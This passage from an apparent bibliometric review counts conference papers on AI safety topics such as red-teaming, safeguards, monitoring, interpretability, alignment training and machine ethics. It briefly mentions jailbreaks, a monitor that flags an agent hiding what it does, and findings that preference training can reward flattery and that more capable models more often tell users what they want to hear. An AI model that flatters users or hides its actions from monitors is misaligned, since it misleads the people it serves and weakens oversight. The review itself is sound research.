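Work on chatbots also goes by new names, including red-teaming and safeguards. Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, and jailbreaks are the best-known result. Safeguards are protections around a model, such as a filter that screens requests. The two datasets that use the frontier definition count these topics separately from adversarial robustness, and their numbers differ a lot.

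| Topic | AI Safety Research Tracker, 2019–2026 | Share of its 2,328 safety papers | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 | Share of their 2,182 safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% | 127 | 5.8% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% | 422 | 19.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% | 124 | 5.7% |
| All three | 783 | 33.6% | 673 | 30.8% |

The totals in the last row are much closer than the individual counts, which suggests that the projects differ mostly in which of the three labels they assign. A paper that finds a new jailbreak and then trains the model to resist it could go under any of the three, but each dataset gives a paper one main topic. If Silva and Oduro's model tended to label such papers as red-teaming and the Tracker's model tended to label them as adversarial robustness, the counts would look much like these.

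Nobody has tested that explanation directly. Silva and Oduro checked their topic labels against a second language model, which agreed on 85% of the papers, with a kappa of 0.83. But they compared groups of topics, and red-teaming and adversarial robustness belong to the same group, so a paper could switch from one to the other without affecting the agreement. The labels aren't arbitrary, since 22% of the abstracts under red-teaming mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 7% of those under adversarial robustness. The two topics seem to differ on average, even if the boundary between them is unclear.

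The datasets also contain different papers. At most 1,320 of the Tracker's 2,328 safety papers can be in both, because 999 are from 2026 and nine are from 2019, years that Silva and Oduro don't cover. Silva and Oduro also cover language conferences, which suit papers on prompts, and this may explain why they count more red-teaming papers over a shorter period. Their stricter rule on vision models may help explain why they count fewer papers on adversarial robustness.

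By either count, nearly a third of the safety papers are about attacking or protecting models. Most of them must be recent, because both datasets contain few safety papers from before 2024. Work on red-teaming and safeguards has therefore grown quickly, but about three years of substantial output is too little to rule out a temporary burst. The work is more likely to last because many methods from the older literature on adversarial examples carry over, and presumably many of the researchers do too.

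### Out-of-distribution detection

Anomaly detection has a clearer connection to the agendas. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel posted their baseline method for out-of-distribution detection in October 2016, four months after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and their introduction cites that paper when it describes error detection as a concern of AI safety. The method uses numbers that a classifier already produces. If the network gives class $k$ the score $z_k$, the baseline converts the scores to probabilities and keeps the largest:

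$$s(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A low $s(x)$ suggests that the input is unfamiliar or that the classifier will get it wrong. With three classes and scores of 4, 1 and 0, the largest probability is 0.94. With scores of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, it is only 0.51. A system with a threshold of 0.7 would accept the first answer and send the second to a person. The method often fails, because networks can assign a high probability to one class even when the input is unlike anything in their training data. This gave later researchers a simple baseline to improve on.

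Benchmarks and surveys followed. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2021 survey by Jingkang Yang and colleagues, treats anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition, outlier detection and out-of-distribution detection as versions of one broad problem. OpenOOD, a 2022 benchmark, tests many detection methods under the same conditions. By 2024 the literature had a citation cluster prominent enough for ETO to single out. *AI Safety for Everyone* uses the baseline paper as one of two works, chosen by citation count, to represent research on noise and outliers, the largest of its eight types of risk.

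These signs point towards wide adoption, but the best measure, a count of accepted papers by year, is missing because neither the Tracker nor Silva and Oduro have a category for out-of-distribution detection. Both also leave out the specialised computer vision conferences, which probably published many of the papers, since the standard tests use images. A keyword count could miss papers because of the five names. For example, a search for only "out-of-distribution detection" would miss a paper on open-set recognition that solves nearly the same task.

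Whether the subfield is seldom labelled as safety depends on the definition. Silva and Oduro put uncertainty estimation for narrow models in their reliability class, so a paper that improves on the baseline would normally fall outside their safety count, even with a discussion of safety in its introduction. The review behind *AI Safety for Everyone* includes the baseline, and ETO's broad definition would probably include most of its successors. The frontier datasets are therefore not evidence that researchers ignored this part of the agendas. Out-of-distribution detection probably counts as adopted, given its benchmarks, its citation cluster and almost ten years of continuing work. This conclusion is less certain than the one on adversarial robustness because there is no measured share and no breakdown of who wrote the papers.

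### Monitoring highly capable models

The 2021 agenda placed anomaly detection under monitoring, but the frontier definition limits monitoring to a newer activity, watching highly capable models for signs of misbehaviour. For instance, a monitor might read an AI agent's written reasoning and alert a person if the agent seems to be hiding what it is doing. A reader who looks for anomaly detection under monitoring in the newer datasets will find 53 monitoring papers in the Tracker (2.3% of its safety papers) and 18 in Silva and Oduro (0.8%).

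The small counts partly reflect the choice of labels. A filter that checks a chatbot's conversations for requests about weapons is a monitor in the ordinary sense, and it detects misuse, which was a goal of the 2021 agenda, but a classifier may well label a paper about it as safeguards. If every safeguards paper also counted as monitoring, the totals would be 252 in the Tracker and 142 in Silva and Oduro's data. Those totals are surely too high, since a safeguard can also work by changing the model itself. The true figure for monitoring in a broad sense is probably between the small counts and these totals.

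In the narrow sense, monitoring doesn't yet count as adopted. According to the Tracker's makers, it started from essentially zero, so its share has risen, but 18 papers across ten venues and six years is very little. Chance alone could move that count by four in either direction. Older work on anomaly detection can't make up for this, because a method that detects when a photograph is unlike the training images has no obvious way to detect that a capable agent is pursuing the wrong goal through ordinary-looking actions.

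### Did adversarial examples draw effort away?

Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of adversarial examples led researchers to neglect related problems, but their own clusters can't test this. Supporting it would require evidence that people who would have worked on distributional shift or anomaly detection chose adversarial examples instead.

*AI Safety for Everyone* provides some evidence against the claim that the prestige of work on adversarial attacks pulled researchers away from everything else. Adversarial attacks come sixth among its eight types of risk by number of papers, behind noise and outliers, lack of monitoring and even unsafe exploration. One would expect a higher rank if the claim were true. But changing data distributions, the neighbouring topic that Toner and Acharya had most reason to worry about, come seventh, and the review's search for the word "robust" favoured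 papers on noise. The ranking therefore weakens the general claim but leaves open the narrower one that prestige pulled researchers away from distributional shift.

Researchers also took up data poisoning, a related topic. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the topic first appeared in the mid-2000s and that researchers studied it widely in the late 2010s, when adversarial examples took off. The survey covers only about 80 papers that its authors chose, and more than 65% of them were on a preprint server, so it can't establish how large the topic was at conferences. The timing does fit a different explanation, in which adversarial examples drew people into machine learning security and some of them moved on to nearby problems. Out-of-distribution detection also fits this explanation, since it started during the boom in adversarial examples and grew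 alongside it. Waseda's list for August 2026 includes a paper on methods that detect both out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial attacks.

Adversarial examples may have become popular because progress on them was easy to measure, rather than because they were prestigious. Rando and colleagues describe the early problems as having clear goals, simple models and straightforward scores, and a doctoral student can finish a paper on a problem like that. Out-of-distribution detection has the same advantages. Distributional shift is harder to define, because data can change in endless ways and a method that works on a new hospital's scans may be useless for noisy speech. If ease of measurement attracted researchers, making adversarial examples less prestigious would not have moved them to distributional shift, though a good benchmark for distributional shift might have.

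Each topic's yearly share of papers at the same conferences would help to separate these explanations. If work on adversarial examples displaced work on neighbouring topics, those topics' shares should have fallen after 2017 as the adversarial share rose. Silva and Oduro's reliability class contains many of the relevant papers from 2020 onwards, and they plan to release their labels, but a proper test would have to start several years earlier. It would also have to follow individual authors, since a topic's share can fall even if nobody stops working on it.

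## Interpretability and alignment training

Interpretability and alignment training make up about half of the safety papers in the two datasets that use the frontier definition. Attacks on models and defenses against those attacks make up nearly a third. The table also includes scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise a system whose work people can't easily check.

| Topic | AI Safety Research Tracker, 2019–2026 | Share of its 2,328 safety papers | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 | Share of their 2,182 safety papers |
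|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% | 761 | 34.9% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% | 113 | 5.2% |

Interpretability is the largest safety topic in both datasets, with just over 1% of all accepted papers in each. Alignment training is second in the Tracker and third in Silva and Oduro's data, where red-teaming leads it by only 24 papers and a few borderline labels could reverse their order.

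### A falling share and a growing output

Silva and Oduro report that interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. That looks like a decline, but there were 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, so the number of papers on the topic rose from 19 to about 417. The share fell because safety papers as a whole multiplied even faster:

$$\frac{417/19}{1{,}282/34} \approx \frac{22}{38} \approx 0.58.$$

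The topic therefore kept 58% of its earlier share of safety research. Its share of all accepted papers rose from 0.27% to 2.07%, more than sevenfold, and this is the share that matters for adoption. (The figures include monitoring, but that accounts for only 18 papers over the six years.)

| Group of topics | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and monitoring | 19 papers (55.9%) | 417 papers (32.5%) |
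| Attacks, defences, alignment training and tests for harmful behaviour | 6 papers (18%) | about 770 papers (60%) |
| Agent foundations | 6 papers (17.6%) | 8 papers (0.6%) |
| Everything else | 3 papers | about 90 papers |

Silva and Oduro link the growth of attacks, alignment training and safeguards to the spread of chatbots. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how idealised agents reason and choose, produced six to eight papers a year at both the start and the end of the period, while the other subfields grew. Silva and Oduro are therefore wrong to say that it almost disappeared.

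The 2020 share is based on only 19 of 34 papers, so sampling error alone means the underlying share could have been anywhere from about 40% to 71%. A fall is still likely, but it may have been much smaller than 23 points. In the Tracker, by contrast, adversarial robustness was the largest topic until 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. The two datasets agree on which topic is larger only once there are enough papers that a few borderline cases don't change the result.

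### Explaining decisions and studying internals

"Interpretability" covers two kinds of research with different users. One kind, explanation methods, helps people understand a particular decision by a model. A common technique is to hide parts of a photograph one at a time and see when the classifier's answer changes. This needs no knowledge of what happens inside the model.

Researchers who study model internals, often called mechanistic interpretability, try to work out how a model computes its answers. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few features. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something recognisable, such as a French word or a bug in a program. They can then strengthen or suppress a feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of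 this work, includes sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis but excludes "purely surface-level explanations" and methods that only vary a model's inputs, which shows how separate the two literatures have become.

| Source | Explanation methods | Model internals |
|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | Reliability, or ethics if meant for affected people | Safety |
| AI Safety Research Tracker | Mostly in its class for reliability and explainable AI | Safety |
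| ETO | Safety | Probably safety |
| AI Index | Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability, if a keyword matches |
| Toner and Acharya's clusters | Included | Included |

The 657 and 761 papers are therefore mostly about the internals of models. They leave out much of the older research on explanations, which had reached the main conferences well before the 2021 agenda. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, included only five papers from 2014 and three from 2015. The number of papers, as opposed to their share of all publications, rose steadily from 2016, and the number from NeurIPS, which supplied more than any other conference, rose sharply in 2018 and 2020.

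*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) collected 5,199 papers on explainable AI and found that a growing proportion belonged to fields outside computer science. A count restricted to machine learning conferences would miss those papers. If explanation methods became less common at NeurIPS, this might be because doctors and social scientists had adopted them and published elsewhere.

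Safety papers on other topics also commonly analyse a model's internals. Silva and Oduro found that 37.6% of the safety papers in their sample, about 820, do so, which is at least 59 more papers than have interpretability as their main topic. For example, a paper on jailbreaks might look for the internal signal that makes a chatbot refuse.

### Did European law encourage explanation research?

Toner and Acharya suggested that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) might explain why the European Union came a close second to the United States in interpretability. There is some evidence for a link. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) mapped which words appear together in the titles, abstracts and keywords of papers, and found a shift towards explainable AI around 2018, the year the law took effect. Some researchers also give the law as a reason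 for their work. In *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (2021), Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani start from a "Right to Explanation" and design interactive explanations to satisfy it.

The date is weak evidence, though. Researchers must have written many of the papers published in 2018 before the law took effect that May, although they had known its text since 2016. Neural networks were also spreading quickly in those years, which gave researchers everywhere a growing number of opaque models to explain. The United States published more on interpretability than the EU, although the law did not apply there. The EU also ranked second in reward learning, where a right to an explanation has no obvious relevance, so its high rank in interpretability needs no special cause. The law might explain how close the EU came to the United States in interpretability.

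European policymakers may also have increased this research by funding it, whether or not the law obliged any company to use the results. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under the GDPR, acknowledges a European Research Council grant for a project on explainable AI, a second EU research grant and an Italian AI programme that the EU also funded. The same political concern probably led to both the law and some of the grants, so their effects are hard to separate.

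The law probably encouraged some European work on explaining decisions to people, but there is little reason to think it caused the worldwide growth. It is even less likely to have caused the later rise in work on model internals, because a circuit diagram of a language model would not help someone who was refused a loan.

### Whether other researchers use the results

A topic can have many papers that only its own specialists read. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested this in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, in *From Insights to Actions*. They built a network of 185,384 papers, made up of all papers from two leading NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, plus every paper those cited or were cited by.

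ACL and EMNLP have had a submission track for "interpretability and analysis" since 2020. The track grew from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023, faster than any other track that existed throughout that period. To label papers from outside the two conferences, Mosbach and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a paper's track from its title and abstract. Its performance across all tracks was only moderate, with an F1 score of 0.61 (F1 combines the share of a track's papers that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions for that track that are correct, and 1 is perfect). It was more reliable on the most important decision, whether a paper belonged to interpretability and analysis, with 78% accuracy on one test set and 88% on another.

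The study measured how often a randomly chosen paper from one track had more citations than a randomly chosen paper from another, which avoids giving too much weight to a few famous papers. In 2023, an interpretability paper had more citations than a machine translation paper 57.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models did better than interpretability that year. Most of the citations to interpretability papers came from other tracks, but this was equally true of other topics.

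Mosbach and colleagues also read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers from outside interpretability that one of the subfield's ten most-cited papers had strongly influenced, according to the database Semantic Scholar. Over a third of them proposed new methods. But 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability showed no strong influence from any interpretability paper. Most citations to influential interpretability work were for background rather than for a method or a result for comparison.

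Their survey of 138 NLP researchers and practitioners had similar results. Of the 61% of respondents who didn't work on interpretability, 60% said it gave them research ideas and 65% said it changed how they thought about what models can do. Most respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did, possibly because outsiders mostly see the best papers while specialists are familiar with the average ones.

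These results depend on a very broad definition, since the track covers any work that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave, including tests of their limitations. One of the study's examples of influence is that new methods for reducing bias cite datasets of stereotypes. Those citations show influence, but they don't show that anyone used a discovery about a model's internals. In 2023 the track had 160 papers at two conferences, as many as Silva and Oduro confirmed for all safety topics at ten conferences, so many papers in the track must fall outside the frontier definition of safety.

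The study has other limitations. It left out a specialised workshop, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, and the blog posts where much mechanistic work appears. Doctoral students made up 41% of the survey's respondents, and people who think interpretability is useless were probably less likely to answer.

Its data also end in 2023, before most of the growth in the frontier datasets. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) still relies on the 2024 study for its claim that most citations don't credit interpretability with changes to how people train, build or test models, which suggests that nobody has done a newer one. It also reports that in the AxBench comparison, prompting or further training a language model often steered its behaviour better than interpretability methods did. Even at a 2025 ICML workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submissions drew criticism from at least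 one reviewer for not being actionable enough.

Interpretability research therefore meets the criteria of a rising share and continuing work, and other researchers read it. Its weakness is that it has no agreed measure of success. A tenth of the answers to a survey question about what the subfield lacks mentioned consensus on reliable methods. Researchers can use RobustBench to compare defences, but they have no equally accepted score for comparing how correct different accounts of a model's internals are. They took up the topic despite the lack of benchmarks, but that lack makes it harder to tell whether the papers build on one another.

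### From robots to chatbots

Alignment training grew out of a problem in robotics. Engineers find it hard to write down a reward that captures everything that matters in a task like driving or folding laundry. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward from a person's behaviour. If a driver slows down near schools even when the road is empty, the inferred reward should penalise speed near schools.

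Toner and Acharya found mostly robotics research in their clusters because reward learning usually relies on reinforcement learning, which researchers had used most in robotics. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Toner and Acharya did know of individual researchers who were motivated by concern about badly specified goals.

Demonstrations don't help if nobody can perform the task well, but people can often tell which of two attempts is better. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing agents from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. Christiano and his co-author Dario Amodei had also helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* a year earlier, so this work came directly from people behind that paper's research agenda. Developers later applied the same method to language models,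 with people comparing written answers instead of video clips.

The method usually has two stages. A reward model $r$ gives every answer a score, and the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person will prefer:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

If answer $a$ scores 2 and answer $b$ scores 1, the reward model predicts that raters will choose $a$ about 73% of the time. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the choices raters made. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. It learns whatever the raters liked, including flattery if they preferred answers that agreed with them.

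*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, still lists inverse reinforcement learning and human feedback together, in a category for teaching models objectives that match human ones. The two are intellectually connected, but a roboticist who published on learning from demonstrations in 2012 and a language-model researcher who published on human feedback in 2025 may have little in common beyond the idea of a learned reward. The clusters from 2021 are therefore a poor baseline for measuring how much alignment training has grown since.

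The alignment training label in the newer data may also cover more than one kind of work. Silva and Oduro make alignment training the only topic in a group called "Capability Control & Unlearning". Unlearning means making a trained model forget something, such as how to produce a toxin. Some of the 398 papers are probably about unlearning and have nothing to do with human preferences.

### Safety research or product research?

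A chatbot that follows instructions is safer in one sense and also easier to sell, so companies would have funded much of this work even if no one had written a safety agenda. This leaves open whether researchers took up the safety problem or a method that happened to improve products.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to answer part of this with data in *Safetywashing*. The title is their term for presenting an ordinary improvement in AI as progress on safety. They tested whether models that are better in general also score better on a safety benchmark. If they do, a company could improve its safety score just by training a larger model. Hendrycks, who co-wrote the 2021 agenda, also co-wrote this paper.

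Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that best captures how the models differ. This sum, the capabilities score, accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the twelve tests. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark arranged so that a higher score meant a safer model. Spearman's measure compares rankings:

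$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. If both lists rank five models in the same order except for two neighbours that are swapped, the sum of the squared differences is 2 and the correlation is 90%. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capabilities |
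|---|---|
| Alignment: people's votes in Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Alignment: conversations in MT-Bench, with a language model as judge | 78.7% |
| Scalable oversight: GPQA and QuALITY, two sets of difficult questions | 77.7% and 88.8% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% |
| Harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |
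| Bias (three benchmarks) | −37.3% to 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three sets of attacks) | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −87.5% to −81.1% |

Scores on around half the benchmarks mostly rose with general capability. A negative correlation means that more capable models did worse. For example, more capable models were more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Ren and colleagues conclude that alignment benchmarks are much like other tests of capability, and that many arguments for treating alignment as separate rest on "distinctions without a difference".

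This conclusion is too strong for Chatbot Arena, one of the two alignment benchmarks. The capabilities score accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the twelve capability tests, so a typical test should correlate with it at roughly $\sqrt{0.708}$, or 84%. MT-Bench comes close to that at 78.7%, but Chatbot Arena is well below it at 62.1%. The estimates are also rough. If the 26 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 62.1% would run from about 31% to 81%. Many of them are closely related, such as larger and smaller versions of the same design, so the true interval is probably wider.

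The result also depends on what counts as alignment. Developers use alignment training both to make chatbots helpful and to make them refuse dangerous requests. Ren and colleagues measured helpfulness under "alignment" but put refusals, which they measured with jailbreak tests, under "security", where the correlations with capability were negative. If they had counted the jailbreak tests as alignment too, they would have reported that some alignment benchmarks follow capability and others don't, as they did for ethics.

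Another objection is that a researcher can compare two training methods on the same model, so that general capability can't explain the difference. Ren and colleagues anticipate this and reply that norms of controlling for capability tend to erode. Early work on images with blur or noise used scores that corrected for general accuracy, but later work returned to scores that didn't. This history is a good reason for developers not to advertise these benchmarks as evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that a carefully controlled paper on alignment training contributes nothing to safety.

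The paper tested benchmarks, not researchers' motives, and the evidence on motives is mixed. Silva and Oduro confirmed a paper as safety research only if, judging by its abstract, safety was at least as important as its other goals. Their 398 papers should therefore exclude work that uses human feedback only to make models write better code. About 17% of the abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 11% for safety papers in general. But the confirmation step was the least reliable label in their study, and abstracts show only how authors present their work. Ren and colleagues point out that researchers may describe ordinary work as safety to please grantmakers, and that readers tend to accept anything from a safety team as safety research.

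*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found that 39% of the leading companies' relevant safety papers were about improving human feedback. This focus could be commercially motivated, but the category includes cases where people might struggle to judge a model's answers, which is close to the agendas' original concern. Companies may also keep their most profitable training methods secret, so their papers may not accurately reflect what they work on.

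On this evidence, machine learning researchers have adopted alignment training as a method. Many of them also present it as safety research, but it is unknown how many would have worked on it without a concern for safety. Publication counts can't show this, because the same experiment may appear in a paper written to improve a product or in one written to prevent an accident.

### Scalable oversight as the harder test

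The safety problem is easier to see in scalable oversight because it addresses cases where ordinary human feedback fails. If a model writes ten thousand lines of code, a rater may prefer the version that looks tidy and miss the security hole. One proposed solution is debate, in which two models argue about an answer and a person judges. Another is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which researchers test whether a strong model can learn the right behaviour from a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels.

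The 2016 agenda listed scalable oversight as one of its five problems, but the topic accounts for only 0.3% of all accepted papers in the Tracker and less than 0.2% in Silva and Oduro's data. Ren and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was popular with researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic who had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, but had drawn little interest in the wider field. They gave no figures, and the topic may have spread since.

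They also argue that the topic has little content of its own, because scores on GPQA and QuALITY follow capability so closely. This is less convincing than their result for MT-Bench. They measured how well models answer the questions themselves, whereas an oversight experiment can use the same questions to test whether a model can help a person who doesn't know the answer reach it. If non-experts get 40% right alone and 60% after watching a debate, the experiment's result is the 20-point gain, which can't be inferred from a model's own GPQA score.

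Ren and colleagues warn that researchers increasingly use "scalable oversight" to mean feedback on each step of a model's reasoning, often simply to improve its mathematics. If the classifiers accepted such papers, even the counts of 164 and 113 are too high. The counts may also miss papers on the original problem that were classified as alignment training. The totals could therefore be too high or too low, but they would have to be several times too low for scalable oversight to match alignment training. Scalable oversight has some presence at the main conferences but doesn't yet count as adopted.

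## Machine ethics, fairness and privacy

The 2021 agenda placed both scalable oversight and machine ethics under alignment, but the conference datasets have a category only for scalable oversight. Any estimate of the size of machine ethics therefore has to come from other evidence. Fairness and privacy are easier to count, although the agendas mentioned them only as related topics.

### Where machine ethics papers end up

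The category closest to machine ethics in Silva and Oduro's data is "Normative & philosophical foundations", one of their 20 ethics topics. It has 313 papers from 2020–2025, or 0.45% of all accepted papers. Judging by its name, it also includes philosophical work unrelated to how machines make decisions. Some machine ethics papers are probably in other categories. For example, a paper on training a language model to follow moral principles could count as alignment training, and a paper on testing a chatbot's moral judgements could count as general machine learning.

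Roytburg and Miller include "machine ethics" among their ethics keywords, but their instructions to the language model put value alignment under safety. A paper that penalises a game-playing agent for stealing would count as ethics if its abstract mentioned "machine ethics", and as mixed if it also mentioned "reward hacking". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list "Normative and Moral Reasoning" as a strategy of AI ethics. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider machine ethics a form of alignment, but these projects mostly classify it as ethics, so a count of safety papers would miss it even if the field were growing.

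### Two surveys of ethical machines

Machine ethics is older than the agendas. For *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) searched eight databases for the word "implementation" together with terms such as "machine ethics", "robot ethics" and "artificial moral agents". The search returned 706 results, including duplicates. They kept only papers that focused mainly on ethical behaviour and described a system in enough detail to build it. After following up related work, they had 49 papers describing 48 systems.

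The papers go back to 1994, and 24 of them date from 2015–2018, or about six a year across all the databases. Most of the systems work top-down, meaning the designer writes an ethical theory into the program. A typical system might check each possible action against a list of duties. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that researchers in the field rarely publish their code.

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed systems that learn from rewards, which earlier surveys had mostly left out. The team found 605 results up to January 2024 and narrowed them to 62 papers according to their introduction, or 48 according to their description of the selection. In the largest group of papers, researchers changed the reward so that the agent gained more, or lost less, by choosing the ethical option. Two papers used a "vegan" version of Pac-Man in which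 eating the ghosts was wrong. Several others, all from one team, used a game in which agents had to put rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at each other.

Few teams used the same test, and they usually compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics rather than with another team's agent. The literature therefore had no lasting benchmark. Vishwanath and colleagues also found papers that seemed to be more about preferences than ethics, such as one on a robot chef that learns what its owner likes to eat. Some of these probably turned up because the search included the term "value alignment".

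The two surveys together contain at most 111 papers. Carlini's list of preprints on adversarial examples grew by an average of 2,200 a year, which is more than 111 every three weeks. The comparison is a little unfair because the list accepts any paper on its subject, whereas Tolmeijer and colleagues left out purely theoretical work and Vishwanath and colleagues covered only reinforcement learning. But even if the surveys missed nine papers in ten, all the research on ethical machines would equal about six months of preprints on adversarial examples.

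### Moral reasoning in language models

In 2020, Hendrycks and others released the ETHICS dataset, which tests whether a language model's moral judgements about short written scenarios match those of people. Researchers were still citing it in 2026, for example in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, which also describes two other shared datasets. Social Chemistry 101 has 100,000 situations with everyday rules of thumb, and the Moral Machine has 40 million human decisions about what a self-driving car should do in a dilemma.

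These datasets give the subject common tests, which work on reinforcement learning lacked. Citations to ETHICS are still weak evidence of adoption, since this citation appears in a summary of related work and many others may come from developers who only report a score. Ren and colleagues found that scores on everyday ethical knowledge mostly rise with general capability, so a higher score may only mean that the model is larger.

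Major conferences have accepted some papers on machine ethics. ICML 2023 accepted the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which measures how agents in text-based games trade rewards against ethical behaviour. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) cites both MACHIAVELLI and *The staircase of ethics*, an EMNLP 2025 paper on how models rank values as a dilemma gets harder. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) cites another EMNLP 2025 paper, on structured moral reasoning, and a paper from AIES. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) cites an ICLR 2025 paper that tests language models on trolley problems in many languages.

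That makes at least four papers in 2025 at the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro cover, including one at a specialised ethics conference. The true number must be higher, because these are only papers that a few later studies happened to cite. If the 313 papers on normative foundations were spread over the years like ethics papers in general, about 90 would be from 2025, which gives a rough upper figure. These two counts would put machine ethics at between 0.02% and 0.45% of accepted papers that year. A few dozen papers seems more likely than either extreme, but no one has counted them.

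At least six preprints on moral judgement or reasoning in language models appeared between February and October 2026, including *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* and *Consistency Is Not Validity*, which took 185 dilemmas from four novels.

Tolmeijer's 48 systems were meant to act on moral considerations, whereas many newer papers test what moral judgements a language model already makes. *MoReBench* (2025) evaluates the reasoning as well as the conclusion. But a chatbot that reasons well about a trolley problem could still help a user deceive someone. MACHIAVELLI is closer to the 2021 agenda, whose goal was agents that behave morally while they pursue rewards.

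### Was moral decision-making neglected?

In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a 2022 forum post, Hendrycks and a colleague gave moral decision-making their highest rating for neglect, calling it "extremely neglected" and writing that a handful of people were working on it. They also proposed AI systems that do original moral philosophy, which they said nobody was working on.

The estimate of "a handful" is too low for machine ethics as a whole, since Tolmeijer and colleagues had 45 authors to contact when they wanted to check their descriptions of existing systems. But the post is about problems that suit machine learning experiments, and most of the older systems followed hand-written rules. The estimate is plausible for models that learn about wellbeing or fairness from data, but it isn't independent, because Hendrycks was among the few people doing this work and hoped that others would join.

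The post also suggests that the neglect may exist because few machine learning researchers have taken a course in normative ethics, and because associating alignment with ethics might intimidate technical researchers. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which computer scientists who don't consult a philosopher implement a faulty version of an ethical theory.

The estimate is now out of date. The ICLR paper on trolley problems alone has twelve authors, including well-known university researchers in language processing and machine learning. The subject has outside authors, shared datasets and several years of papers, but it doesn't yet count as adopted, because its share of accepted papers is tiny and nobody has measured whether that share is rising.

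### Fairness and privacy

Fairness and privacy have far more papers. The table gives Silva and Oduro's counts for ethics research at all ten conferences in 2020–2025.

| Group of topics | Papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | 1,778 | 2.6% |
| Privacy and surveillance | 976 | 1.4% |
| Normative and philosophical foundations | 313 | 0.5% |
| Accountability and transparency | 194 | 0.3% |
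| Participation and power | 194 | 0.3% |
| Governance and law | 183 | 0.3% |
| Auditing | 178 | 0.3% |

Fairness has more papers than interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training combined (1,581). About half of the fairness papers, 883, are about how systems allocate things like loans and jobs. Another 690 are about stereotypes and social bias, and 205 are about systems that work less well for some groups, such as a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with one accent.

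Fairness has stayed near 40% of ethics papers and privacy near 22%. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, so fairness papers must have risen from roughly 130 to 490 and privacy papers from roughly 70 to 270. Both nearly quadrupled while the conferences' total output nearly tripled, so both grew as a share of all papers at the conferences.

Almost two-thirds of ethics papers (65.8%) appeared at general machine learning and language conferences. What counts as ethics depends heavily on the conference. Privacy makes up almost half of ethics research at NeurIPS and ICML. FAccT and AIES publish much more on governance, accountability and the participation of affected people, topics that rarely appear at machine learning conferences.

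Part of the reason is probably that privacy has a precise mathematical definition. A training method $M$ is differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record and any set of results $S$,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S).$$

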